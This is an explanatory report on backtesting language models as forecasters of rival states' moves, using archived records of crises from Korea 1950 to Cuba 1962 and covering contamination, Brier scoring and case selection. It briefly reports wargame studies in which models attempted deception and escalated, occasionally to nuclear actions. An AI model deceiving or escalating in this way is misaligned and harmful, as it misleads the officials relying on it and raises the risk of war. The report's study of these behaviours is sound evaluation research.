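# Backtesting language models as forecasters of adversary behavior in historical crises

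## Why test language models on past crises

In an international crisis, a leader's most pressing question to an adviser is usually what the other side will do next, such as whether the troops on the border will cross it or the ships will turn back at the blockade line. Policymakers cannot attend another country's foreign policy deliberations, as Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, notes in the essay *AI and expertise*. They rely on an intelligence service to watch the other side and interpret what it does. Governments are now trying out language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as another source of answers.

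A backtest is one way to find out how much to trust those answers. It tests a forecaster on past events, using only information available before each event. The tester picks a moment in an old crisis, gives the model documents that existed then, asks it to predict the rival's next move, and compares the prediction with what the rival did. Investors similarly test trading rules on old prices. The main reason to use past crises is that new ones are too rare. Any adviser judged only on live crises would need decades to build a record, and some of its mistakes in that time could lead to war.

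Human analysts have a similar problem. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, observed that analysts get little systematic feedback. Even when an event they predicted happens, they seldom learn whether it happened for the reasons they expected. Heuer also describes an experiment by Paul Slovic that amounts to a small backtest. Eight experienced racing handicappers received data on 40 past races, disguised so that nobody could recognise the horses. They ranked the likely top five in each race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information per horse. On average, the extra information did not improve their accuracy, but their confidence kept rising, which made it a poor guide to how accurate they were.

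### Recommending, playing and forecasting

A government can use a language model in a crisis to recommend its own next move, to play the role of a state in a game, or to forecast what a rival will do. These uses are easy to confuse, but a model's good performance in one is weak evidence of how well it will do in the others.

A model's policy recommendation can't be checked against a known right answer. If a model advises a blockade, and the government of the day chose a blockade, nobody can check how an invasion would have turned out. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) was designed to evaluate models where no quantifiable right answer exists, and it uses a set of scenarios to measure what they prefer in foreign policy. The resulting profile of each model's leanings is worth seeing before taking the model's advice, but it does not measure whether the model can anticipate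 what Moscow or Beijing will do.

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people or models choose actions for the parties. A language model in a wargame acts for a state over many turns. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne set language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises and found that they predicted their opponents' actions, attempted deception and adapted to experience. Claude Sonnet 4 played patiently in open-ended scenarios but was vulnerable to an opponent's nuclear gamble when a deadline loomed. Predicting an opponent's actions looks close to what a leader wants from a forecaster, but every opponent in these games was another language model, so a model that predicted well had shown only that it could anticipate another model. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2026) argues that such games help people who want to understand language models but offer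 little on nuclear conflict under human control.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland, comes closer to the historical record because it compares the models' actions with human behaviour in territorial superpower disputes from 1945 to 2015. That comparison can show whether models act roughly as leaders tend to, but not whether a model could have predicted, in a particular week, what one government's adversary was about to do. Heuer valued games for loosening analysts' habits, but was clear that gaming gives no "right" answer.

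An adversary forecast is a probability that a rival state will take a stated action by a stated date, such as a 0.3 probability that it will send troops across the ceasefire line by 1 June. Forecasting is the task a backtest can score, because by 2 June the rival either has or hasn't sent the troops. Recommending policy and playing a foreign leader also involve forecasting. A model that recommends a blockade relies on some expectation of how the rival will respond, even if nobody asks for that expectation. An analyst who interviews a simulated foreign president will be tempted to treat the reply as a prediction.

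### Keeping the outcome out

The tester gives the forecaster an information packet of dated documents, all written before the moment of the forecast. For a human analyst who had never heard of the crisis, a packet with no later information would be nearly enough to prevent hindsight. But a language model has also learned from its training text, which almost certainly includes the outcome of any well-known crisis.

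A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who study forecasting in finance, point out that for any period before the cutoff, a tester cannot tell whether the model is forecasting or recalling. A model that has memorised old values of the S&P 500 share index will appear to forecast them very well. Contamination is any route by which knowledge of the outcome reaches the model. Training text is the main route, but a passage from a later memoir included in the packet by accident also contaminates the test, as does a question that nobody would have thought to ask at the time.

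An easy way to limit a model's use of hindsight is simulated ignorance, which means telling the model to ignore what it knows about events after a given date. A model is truly ignorant of an event when its training text ends before the event. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites evidence that prompting a model to "pretend not to know" does not reliably reproduce true ignorance, so it studies a war that began after the tested models' training cutoffs.

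### Scoring a forecast

A forecasting score should penalize a wrong forecast of 0.99 more than a wrong forecast of 0.8. The usual choice is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For one question it is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 has done worse than someone who always answers 0.5.

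Under this formula, a forecaster also can't improve its average score by overstating its confidence. Suppose events of some kind happen with frequency q, and a forecaster always answers p. The average score is then q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero only when p equals q. With q at 0.8, a forecaster who answers 0.8 averages 0.16, and one who answers 0.95 averages 0.1825. Because this difference is small, it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a somewhat overconfident one, and a model's correct forecast of one dramatic crisis is almost no evidence of its skill.

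### Mirror-imaging and escalation bias

An average Brier score measures the size of a forecaster's errors but not their direction, which matters a good deal in a crisis.

Mirror-imaging, as Heuer describes it, is filling gaps in one's knowledge of a rival by assuming that it will do what one's own side would do in similar circumstances. A sign of it is the phrase "if I were a Russian intelligence officer". Heuer's best example dates from 1977, when American agencies had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many analysts, especially those who knew the country least, dismissed the evidence because they thought Pretoria had no enemy against which it could use such a weapon. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the later failure to predict India's nuclear tests, called the habit the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". The American estimate of September 1962 that Moscow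 was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba may be another example.

Heuer accepted that mirror-imaging may be the only option when an analyst has no insight into how the other side thinks, but he warned against putting much confidence in the result. The definition needs some care when applied to a language model, which has no national interest to project. A tester can still ask the model what it would do in the rival's place, then check whether its forecasts follow that answer even when the rival's record suggests otherwise.

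Escalation bias is a steady tendency to choose or predict more severe actions than human decision-makers take. Much of the worry about it comes from a wargame study summarised in the survey *Large Language Models in Politics and Democracy* (2024). The models tended to escalate, with unpredictable spikes of aggression and arms races, and occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions even in neutral scenarios. This is evidence about the actions models choose, but a model could choose cautiously and still repeatedly predict attacks by others. That fault is arguably more dangerous in an adviser, because a leader who expects an attack has a reason to strike first.

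### Who is trying such tools

The CIA is the best-documented case. By January 2025 it had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. The chatbot supports the agency's leader profiles, which are meant to predict behaviour, so its use falls between role-playing and forecasting. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply it had gone into use. He gave no figure for how often the virtual leaders' answers had matched what the real leaders later did.

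*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller, insider account of software for open-ended wargames. In-Q-Tel, the venture fund that the CIA helped to found, built the software and runs games on it with the agency. In April 2025 six people used it to work out a response to a fictional geopolitical scenario, with AI assistants that had set temperaments such as "Pacifist" and "Aggressor". Three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. The survey measured how useful the assistants were to players, and the exercise was not meant to score predictions.

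Snow Globe can also cast models as adversaries, including personas of historical foreign leaders that the team drew from public sources such as Wikipedia. This is harmless in a game but would contaminate a backtest, since a biography usually includes how the crisis ended. The team also noticed that Mistral 7B, a small model, often favored diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned persona should have steered it away from that, and that the larger GPT-3.5 did so less. Models may therefore be biased towards peace, and testers need to measure this bias for each model. In-Q-Tel has already connected the software to a dataset of 496 historical crises, and the team plans to add declassified material, which would give the software much of what a backtest needs.

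In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and would build AI "coworkers" into analysts' software. He added, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts" (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). That summer the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said it could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026).

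The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) set up a wargaming lab called GenWar, which was due to open in 2026. APL's *Generative Wargaming* page advertises exercises for senior commanders and civilian leaders in which AI agents serve "variously as advisers and adversary leaders". DARPA (2025), the Pentagon's research agency, invited proposals for Kallisti, a programme to model what adversaries believe about a situation and predict their behaviour. Kallisti is meant to combine algorithms with human expertise, but the algorithms may not include language models.

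*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. It attributed this to scarce and inconsistent data and to the difficulty of modelling individual leaders, who may act on impulse. Models have improved a great deal since April 2025, but neither obstacle is mainly a matter of model capability. The report also mentions the company Rhombus Power, whose AI reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That success is hard to interpret without a list of the invasions the system predicted that never happened. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that AI entered foreign-policy work before anyone had built the means to evaluate it there. Their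 search of nearly 80,000 papers found 12 that evaluated AI for such work.

### The missing test

The most informative backtest would use archives from both sides of a crisis and a model that cannot know the outcome. One state's archives would show what it expected its rival to do, providing a human score to compare with the model's. The rival's archives would show what its leaders decided and why, including attacks they planned and called off, which an outside observer would record as nothing happening. As of early December 2026, no published backtest appears to combine such archives with such a model.

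Past crises are hard to use as tests, largely because of timing. States open their files decades after a crisis, and by then any current model has trained on the histories. A crisis that happened after a model's training cutoff is too recent to have an open archive. Li and colleagues tested models on 11 moments from the first days of the 2026 Middle East war, giving them only the news public at each one and asking 42 questions whose answers could be checked against later events. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politically ambiguous situations with several actors. This is discouraging because a rival government's next decision usually involves that kind of ambiguity. Li and colleagues did not intend the exercise as a forecasting benchmark, and the governments' deliberations remain secret.

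Other papers each cover one part of the design. In *SocietyBench* (2026), the forecaster sees only events before a chosen date, with every name replaced and every date shifted. It gives probabilities, which are scored against what happened. The disguise makes recall harder, though a model may well recognise a famous crisis under false names. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) kept knowledge of later events out of the models by training twelve small ones from scratch, with one cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. They used these models to predict stock returns rather than crises, and few governments have opened their crisis files for those years.

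Vintage models, which are language models trained only on text from before a chosen date, can be tested on later crises, many of which now have open archives on more than one side. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model with a 1913 cutoff and lists several others, including Talkie, whose cutoff is 1930. *Introducing talkie* suggests that such models could be used to test prediction of the future and, as a first step, measures how surprising short descriptions of later events are to the model. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) instead has people predict Talkie's moral verdicts. With 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), Talkie is also far weaker than the models now available to governments, so if it forecast a crisis poorly, a larger model with the same cutoff might still do better.

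## Choosing crises whose records show both sides

Most famous crises lack complete archives from both sides. A usable case needs dated documents showing what the forecasters knew, a forecast they wrote down at the time, and evidence of what the rival decided and why. The tester also needs to be able to tell where the records have gaps.

Information in a packet has to be dated by when it reached the forecaster, which can be weeks after the event. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. A Soviet air army responded with an alert that included preparations for immediate nuclear use. The US National Security Agency did not report the alert until 2 December, according to papers reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021). A packet for 5 November has to leave the report out, although the alert had already begun.

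Testers score the human analysts on their written forecasts. In American cases, the forecast is usually a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed judgement of the country's intelligence agencies on one question. If analysts wrote nothing down, a tester can show that an event surprised them but cannot give them a Brier score.

The rival's records should show when its leaders made their decisions as well as what they did. A 0.4 probability of invasion may be well calibrated a week before the rival decides to invade, but it is clearly too low after the orders have gone out.

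Censors tend to black out passages that rest on secret sources, which may be the ones that mattered most to the analysts. In the released text of the CIA's *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (1973), for example, blanks interrupt the discussion of what might discourage Egypt from going to war. A model that reads the censored text has less information than the analysts had, so the missing passages may explain a worse forecast than theirs, and an equal score would understate the model's skill. The tester should therefore record the position and length of each blank.

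### Korea, October 1950

In *Critical Situations in the Far East*, finished on 12 October 1950 as American troops pushed into North Korea, CIA analysts concluded that full-scale Chinese intervention was "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union decided on global war. They knew of Chinese troop movements in Manchuria and of warnings from Zhou Enlai, China's premier, but saw "no convincing indications" that Beijing meant to intervene on a full scale. They also thought that the best military moment for it had passed (Teaching American History, a collection of documents for schools, reprints the key sentences).

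The record of China's side is unusually accessible for a crisis of that age. Beijing began publishing a selection of Mao Zedong's papers in the late 1980s, and Russia released cables between Mao and Stalin in the 1990s. Historians have used these documents to follow the decision almost day by day. Mao ordered troops to prepare to enter Korea on 8 October. On 12 October, the date of the American estimate, he suspended the order because Stalin would not promptly send aircraft to protect the troops. China's leaders decided on 13 October to go ahead anyway, and the troops began crossing the Yalu River on 19 October.

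Even a spy in Mao's office could not have been sure on 12 October that China would fight. The analysts were wrong, but the best available probability that day was well below 1, and a model that gave 0.6 would have made a good forecast. Korea is a good test of whether a forecaster gives weight to a rival's public warnings when the military arguments seem to point the other way.

The two archives also contradict each other. The Chinese collection includes a telegram of 2 October in which Mao tells Stalin that China will send troops, but in the message held in Moscow he declines for the time being. Historians now generally think that Mao drafted the Chinese version but never sent it. A tester with only the Chinese collection would have dated the decision too early and judged the American analysts more harshly than they deserved.

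A CIA (1955) study of its own reporting on the intervention can serve as an index for the packet. It lists the relevant papers with their dates, including a memorandum of 8 September 1950 on the probability of direct Chinese intervention. The packet should also preserve the analysts' mistakes. The CIA's *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950), dated 8 November, puts Chinese strength in North Korea at 30,000 to 40,000, when the true figure was several times larger. Correcting the number in a packet for 9 November would give the model knowledge that nobody in Washington had. Transcription errors should be corrected, however. Text recognition software can turn "30,000 to 40,000" into "30,000 60 40,000", so somebody has to check the packet against images of the pages.

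### Egypt and Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, after months in which American analysts had discussed whether Egyptian president Anwar Sadat was bluffing. On 20 April, in *Egyptian Military Intentions*, CIA director Schlesinger (1973) passed on reports that Sadat was talking more seriously and more often about breaking the ceasefire. Two weeks later, in the CIA's *Assessment of Indications of Hostilities Between the Arab States and Israel* (1973), analysts noted a pattern of military moves that could be preparation for war or psychological pressure, and found that it did not give the Arabs "a rational basis for an attack".

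The National Intelligence Estimate of 17 May 1973 is the most useful document, because it contains several forecasts that a tester can score separately. The analysts correctly judged substantial fighting unlikely "in the next few weeks". They thought the danger would probably rise if a UN debate and a summit between Nixon and Brezhnev in June gave Sadat nothing, which is consistent with what followed. But they expected that any war that year would not involve wide-ranging ground combat on the Egyptian front, that Egypt could not seize and hold any of Sinai against Israeli opposition, and that Israel would strike first if Egypt seemed about to attack. In October Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal in force and kept a foothold on the east bank. Israel's government had decided on the morning of the attack not to strike first.

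One sentence in the estimate comes close to Sadat's actual reasoning. If Egypt started a war, the analysts wrote, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains". They had identified his motive, which was to force the great powers to act, but still judged what kind of war was possible by the military balance. On 6 October, according to a declassified American text quoted by the Egyptian news service Enterprise, analysts wrote that an attack "would make little sense for either Cairo or Damascus". After the war had started, they expected the heavy fighting, which lasted about two and a half weeks, to last no more than one, according to an estimate that appears in the Atlanta Jewish Times' *43 Years After Yom Kippur War* (2016).

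This makes 1973 a strong case for separating two judgements that a forecaster can easily confuse, that an attack would fail militarily and that it will not happen. The Egyptian record is weaker because Cairo has opened few of its state papers on the war. Historians rely heavily on memoirs by Sadat and his generals to explain why and when he chose a limited war.

### The Falklands, 1982, and Kuwait, 1990

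Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had made its last full assessment of the threat in July 1981. It expected Argentina to begin with diplomatic and economic pressure, but did not rule out an invasion if hopes of a peaceful transfer of the islands faded. That judgement has no deadline, so it is nearly impossible to score.

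The Argentine evidence is better. A military commission under General Benjamín Rattenbach investigated the ruling junta's handling of the war, and Argentina officially published its report in 2012. The junta had planned to act later in the year but brought the landing forward in the last week of March, during a quarrel over Argentine scrap-metal workers on the island of South Georgia. A British forecaster who gave an April invasion a low probability in February was therefore being reasonable. The case is better suited to testing whether a forecaster updates quickly enough over the final ten days.

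Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 has a richer record of the rival's thinking. After invading Iraq in 2003, American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his ministers and generals. The Conflict Records Research Center in Washington gave scholars access to part of the collection for several years before it closed in 2015, by which time historians had published many transcripts. Saddam's government never had the chance to prune these files for publication, which removes one common distortion. Others remain, because his subordinates had good reason to tell him what he wanted to hear and the captors chose which recordings to translate first.

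American officials disagreed about Iraq's intentions just before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Charles Allen, the intelligence officer responsible for warning, told his superiors in late July that war was likely, while other officials took the Iraqi build-up for a bluff or preparation for a limited land grab. A tester can therefore score the model against several human views instead of one agreed text. The case can also help test whether a forecaster distinguishes a threat meant to extract money from an intention to occupy a country.

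### The Soviet war scare, 1983

Able Archer 83 is the hardest of the six cases because historians disagree about what Soviet leaders believed. In a special estimate of May 1984, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984), American agencies said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. They saw a "very low probability" that the top leadership was seriously worried about the outbreak of nuclear war. They also admitted that they had poor information on the leadership's state of mind, how the Kremlin made policy and how Moscow had interpreted American exercises.

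The CIA's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report* on the Soviet bloc records a meeting at which most participants treated the talk of war as manipulation, but one "disagreed strongly". Agreed estimates tend to leave out this kind of dissent, so such minutes are worth looking for.

In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the episode after more than 75 interviews. It concluded that the analysts had explained away inconvenient facts and had forecast a single outcome instead of comparing several. It also accused them of assuming that Soviet leaders shared America's confidence that it would not start a war, which is close to mirror-imaging. The National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified papers, won the report's release in 2015 after a 12-year effort (National Security Archive, 2025). The board conceded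 that its criticism drew on information nobody had in 1984, chiefly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected in 1985. CIA analysts replied to similar criticism that a 1988 estimate, written with more hindsight, had reached the same broad conclusions as the 1984 estimates.

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used archives across the former Warsaw Pact and found no sign that Soviet leaders considered the exercise a cover for attack. An East German military report stated beforehand that the rehearsal of nuclear war did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Gordievsky had linked the scare to RYaN, the KGB's project for detecting a surprise strike, but RYaN was still in development, and its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting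 after the exercise.

Miles's evidence is strong on the Politburo and weaker on the military and the KGB, whose archives remain largely closed to scholars. Some of it comes from interviews in which former officers recalled events decades later. He notes that historians who use Eastern archives tend to be the most sceptical that war was close, which is a reason to lean toward his view. The State Department's historians concluded in 2021 that the source of the Soviet reaction "remains unclear".

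A backtest should therefore use questions about what Soviet forces did, because nobody can score an answer about whether Soviet leaders feared an attack. On 5 November 1983 Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, read that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany had gone on alert, with perhaps 108 or more aircraft armed and ready at 30 minutes' notice. He advised his commander to watch and not to raise American readiness. That advice is the nearest thing to a forecast from that week, because no national assessment of Soviet intentions existed until months later.

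### India's nuclear tests, 1998

India exploded nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and American intelligence gave no warning. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* quotes Phyllis Oakley, the State Department's intelligence chief, as saying "We were all wrong". George Tenet, the CIA's director, commissioned Admiral Jeremiah's review and accepted that the agencies "did not get it right", in a statement reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Jeremiah Panel*.

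The review explains how the analysts went wrong but contains no dated forecast to score. Tenet later wrote that the timing had caught the agencies by surprise (DNA's *CIA failed to detect Indian nuke tests in 1998*), which suggests that they had thought a test possible but had not expected one that month. India has also released little on the decision, though the Bharatiya Janata Party, which came to power in March 1998, had promised in its manifesto to exercise the option to acquire nuclear weapons. A tester can still check whether a model's forecast takes that promise into account, even though India had not tested a device for 24 years.

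American records are better for India's first nuclear test, in May 1974. In early 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted that India could prepare an underground test without American agencies detecting it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. The forecast concerned detection, not India's intentions, but it was written before the test and proved correct.

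The table gives one question for each crisis that the record can answer without dispute.

| Crisis | Human judgement on record | Evidence from the other side | Question the case can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | 12 October 1950: full-scale Chinese intervention "not probable in 1950" | Mao's papers and Soviet cables, which conflict in places | Will China send troops into Korea on a large scale by 31 December 1950? |
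| Egypt and Israel, 1973 | 17 May 1973: war unlikely for some weeks; 6 October: an attack makes little sense | Mainly Egyptian memoirs | Will Egyptian troops cross the Suez Canal in force by 31 October 1973? |
| Falklands, 1982 | July 1981: invasion possible if hopes of a peaceful transfer fade | Argentina's Rattenbach report | Will Argentine troops land on the Falklands by 30 April 1982? |
| Soviet war scare, 1983 | 5 November 1983: Perroots advises against raising readiness; May 1984: special estimate | East German and Czechoslovak files; few Soviet ones | Will Soviet air units in East Germany go on alert during the NATO exercise? |
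| Kuwait, 1990 | Late July 1990: officials disagree | Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings | Will Iraqi troops occupy Kuwait's capital by 31 August 1990? |
| India, 1998 | No dated forecast; the Jeremiah review came afterwards | Public promises; few official papers | Will India explode a nuclear device by 30 June 1998? |

Korea and Kuwait come closest to meeting all four requirements. The next section uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which also has good files on both sides, to show how to write questions.

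### Where to find the files

*Foreign Relations of the United States* (FRUS) is the State Department's official collection of documents on American foreign policy. It has been published since 1861 and now has more than 550 volumes and over 300,000 documents, all searchable online, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on The Foreign Relations of the United States* of February 2026. It is especially useful for backtesting because its editors have already dated the documents and arranged them by subject.

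The law requires publication within 30 years, and the department is well behind. At the time of that report, 46 volumes were waiting for other agencies to clear them, 25 of them for five years or more. One of the series' historians wrote in War on the Rocks that a recent volume was the 12th to appear of the 52 planned for the Reagan years. The first of 33 planned volumes on the George H. W. Bush administration came out in 2025 and covers an arms control treaty, so a tester who wants the American papers on Kuwait has to look elsewhere for now.

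FRUS mainly shows what Americans knew and thought. For the rival's side, the best starting point is the University of Maryland Digital Archive, which many historians know as the Wilson Center's digital archive. It holds once-secret documents from governments around the world, many in English translation. *A Tribute to the Woodrow Wilson Center* (Kramer, 2025) describes President Trump's March 2025 order to close the center, and the archive has since moved to the university. It lists 16,782 documents from 223 archives, in 36 languages and dated from 1866 to 2024. Its biographical sketches and expert commentary help human readers but would contaminate a packet.

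Coverage is uneven because historians chose to collect papers on particular topics, such as the Cold War, nuclear proliferation and North Korea. A tester will find far more on Moscow's allies in Eastern Europe than on Argentina's junta, for example.

The International Crisis Behavior Project publishes a list of crises with coded information about each. Its current release, version 16, covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021, with 1,131 entries for the states involved. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007) counts an event as a crisis only when a state's leaders see a threat to basic values, know that they have limited time to respond, and think military hostilities are highly likely.

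This dataset contains no secret cables, and scholars wrote its summaries knowing how each crisis ended, so its text should not go in a packet. It is valuable because it gives testers a list of crises that someone else compiled for another purpose. Testers of escalation bias also use it as a baseline for how leaders behave. Its editors revise old entries and add new ones, so a published backtest should name the version it used.

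### How the choice of cases can mislead

The answer to every question in the table is yes, which is a serious defect in a test. This tends to happen when the crises are picked because people remember them. Historians, congressional committees and intelligence agencies study surprise attacks, and they write much less about expected attacks that never came.

A test built only from famous surprise attacks would reward a model for predicting war everywhere. Suppose that of 100 alarms about a possible attack, five end in one. A nervous forecaster always gives an attack a probability of 0.9, and a calm one always says 0.05. On the five attacks alone, the nervous forecaster has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01 and the calm one a very poor 0.90. On all 100 alarms, the nervous forecaster averages 0.77, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, and the calm one averages about 0.05.

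Files on crises that ended in war also cover threats that never materialized, which partly offsets the bias of choosing crises by their outcome. Besides Chinese intervention in Korea, the October 1950 estimate covers possible Soviet intervention there and possible Chinese invasions of Taiwan and Indochina, and neither invasion came. The May 1973 estimate was written during an Arab-Israeli war scare that passed, so a tester can ask a model about June as well as October using nearly the same documents. Scoring every forecast in a document, including the dull ones, keeps the tester from choosing which ones count.

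Even when an adversary appears to have done nothing, a backtest needs its archives to confirm the outcome. The CIA's *Threat of Soviet Intervention in Korea* (1950) reported no sign that Moscow meant to intervene directly. Judged by what the two governments said in public, that was right. But Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions over North Korea from November 1950, and Moscow hid this for decades. The correct answer to a question about whether the Soviet Union intervened therefore depends on how the question defines intervention.

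Researchers can also draw crises at random from the International Crisis Behavior list before looking at any files, and report how many had usable records. This guards against favouring particular cases, but it misses alarms that only analysts noticed, because the list includes only crises in which leaders felt the danger. The sample will also include many crises with almost nothing in the archives, because governments rarely order an inquiry into an attack that didn't happen. The American records on Able Archer are extensive largely because Perroots, about to retire in January 1989, circulated a memorandum about how much the episode still troubled him.

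Analysts' attention can also drop off before an event. The intelligence agencies' own post-mortem on India's 1974 nuclear test found that American analysts wrote less and less about the subject in the 20 months before it. A packet for April 1974 would therefore be thin, and a tester who padded it with material gathered later would be testing a different situation from the one the analysts faced.

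Governments can withdraw records they have already published. In 2022 the FRUS volume that covers Able Archer disappeared from the State Department's website. It returned in January 2025 without the 15 pages that held Perroots's memorandum and the CIA's reply, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Bunk's *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*. An official explained that courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memorandum, and that the department "was not required to provide public notice". The National Security Archive has republished the pages. Anyone building a backtest should keep dated copies of every document, or a second team may be unable to repeat the test.

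Documents released by the other side deserve the same suspicion. Mao's unsent telegram made China's leadership look more resolute than it had been, and for some years historians had little to check it against.

Memoirs and official reviews contain hindsight, sometimes without the writer noticing. In 1988 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, recalled that the president had seen Soviet fears as either a strange paranoia that America could not let bother it or a pretence to be ignored. But in his diary for 18 November 1983, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to reassure them. A tester who had only McFarlane's account would misstate what the White House believed in the month of the exercise.

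The diary belongs in a study of what Reagan knew, and McFarlane's recollections should be left out of packets entirely. Later accounts can help establish what a rival decided, particularly when documents from the time support them, as they do for much of what Miles's interviewees said. A tester who relies on later accounts should state which answers rest on memory alone and drop any question whose answer would change if that memory were wrong.

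## Turning a crisis into scored forecast questions

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began sending large shipments of arms to Cuba, where Fidel Castro's communist government had defeated an American-backed invasion the year before. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites there for nuclear missiles that could reach Washington. President Kennedy announced the discovery and a naval blockade on 22 October, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

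American intelligence agencies wrote down their forecast on 19 September, less than four weeks before the flight. Moscow's side is also well documented, and notes of the leadership's meetings date its approval of the missile plan to late May 1962. The crisis is far too famous to be a fair test of a current model, but it can still show how a tester gets from documents to a score.

### What the analysts forecast

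The CIA's special estimate *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (SNIE 85-3-62, 1962) concluded that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming Castro to deter an American attempt to overthrow him. The analysts thought the Soviets would see that an offensive base might provoke the intervention they hoped to prevent. As deliveries continued, Moscow might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles. Medium- and intermediate-range missiles would give it a considerable military advantage, but sending them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date", and the analysts thought a submarine base more likely. Their conclusions include no probabilities or deadlines.

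The analysts were less confident in the body of the estimate than in its conclusions. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review finished in mid-November, quotes them as writing that Soviet planners had almost certainly considered what Cuban bases could add to their strategic position, and that the contingency "must be examined carefully". They left this warning out of the conclusions. Lehman found no dissents or major disagreements over the final draft.

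John McCone, the CIA's director, disagreed, but he was on his honeymoon in France. He had suggested as early as 10 August that the shipments might include medium-range missiles. On 10 September, in a cable that a State Department editorial note summarises, he argued that the Soviets would hardly build such expensive air defences in Cuba unless they had something to hide. The CIA's estimators considered this argument and rejected it the next day. After reading their conclusions, McCone objected again on 20 September that a Cuban base would strengthen Moscow's bargaining position in other disputes and that Moscow might take unexpected risks to get one.

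McCone correctly predicted the missiles but was partly wrong about when they would arrive. He expected them once the air defences could keep spy planes away, but according to Lehman's reconstruction, the first ones landed between 7 and 15 September, while McCone was still sending his cables. Other senior officials shared his assumption, and Lehman found no record of anyone pressing for flights over the defended areas before 4 October.

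### Kent's defence and his critics

Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA office that produced the estimates, conceded in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that his analysts "came down on the wrong side" but denied that they had handled the evidence badly. Observers in Cuba supplied more than a thousand scraps of information in the six months before the U-2 flight, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of them, none of which had arrived by 19 September, should have "stopped the clock". Lacking direct evidence, the analysts looked at how cautiously Moscow had behaved in earlier crises and how strongly Americans felt about Castro, and they could not see the Soviets taking such a risk "in Cuba of all places". Kent summed up the error as "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

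Kent also rejected the obvious remedies. Analysts who always described the worst case would either tire their readers with false alarms or frighten them into a bad decision. In his experience, asking a team to act as the enemy worked no better. One intelligence service staffed a mock Kremlin partly with former Communists, who soon produced flawless Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered.

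The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel, was much harsher. Its report of February 1963, reprinted in the CIA's *The Aftermath*, blamed poor coverage of Cuba, analysts who held too rigidly to the view that Moscow would not take the risk, and a lack of imagination in reading the few warning signs. The board listed 35 such signs from May to October but admitted that it had chosen them with hindsight. It also complained that nobody had revised the estimate as new reports came in. Lehman found no evidence that the estimate had held back any later decision.

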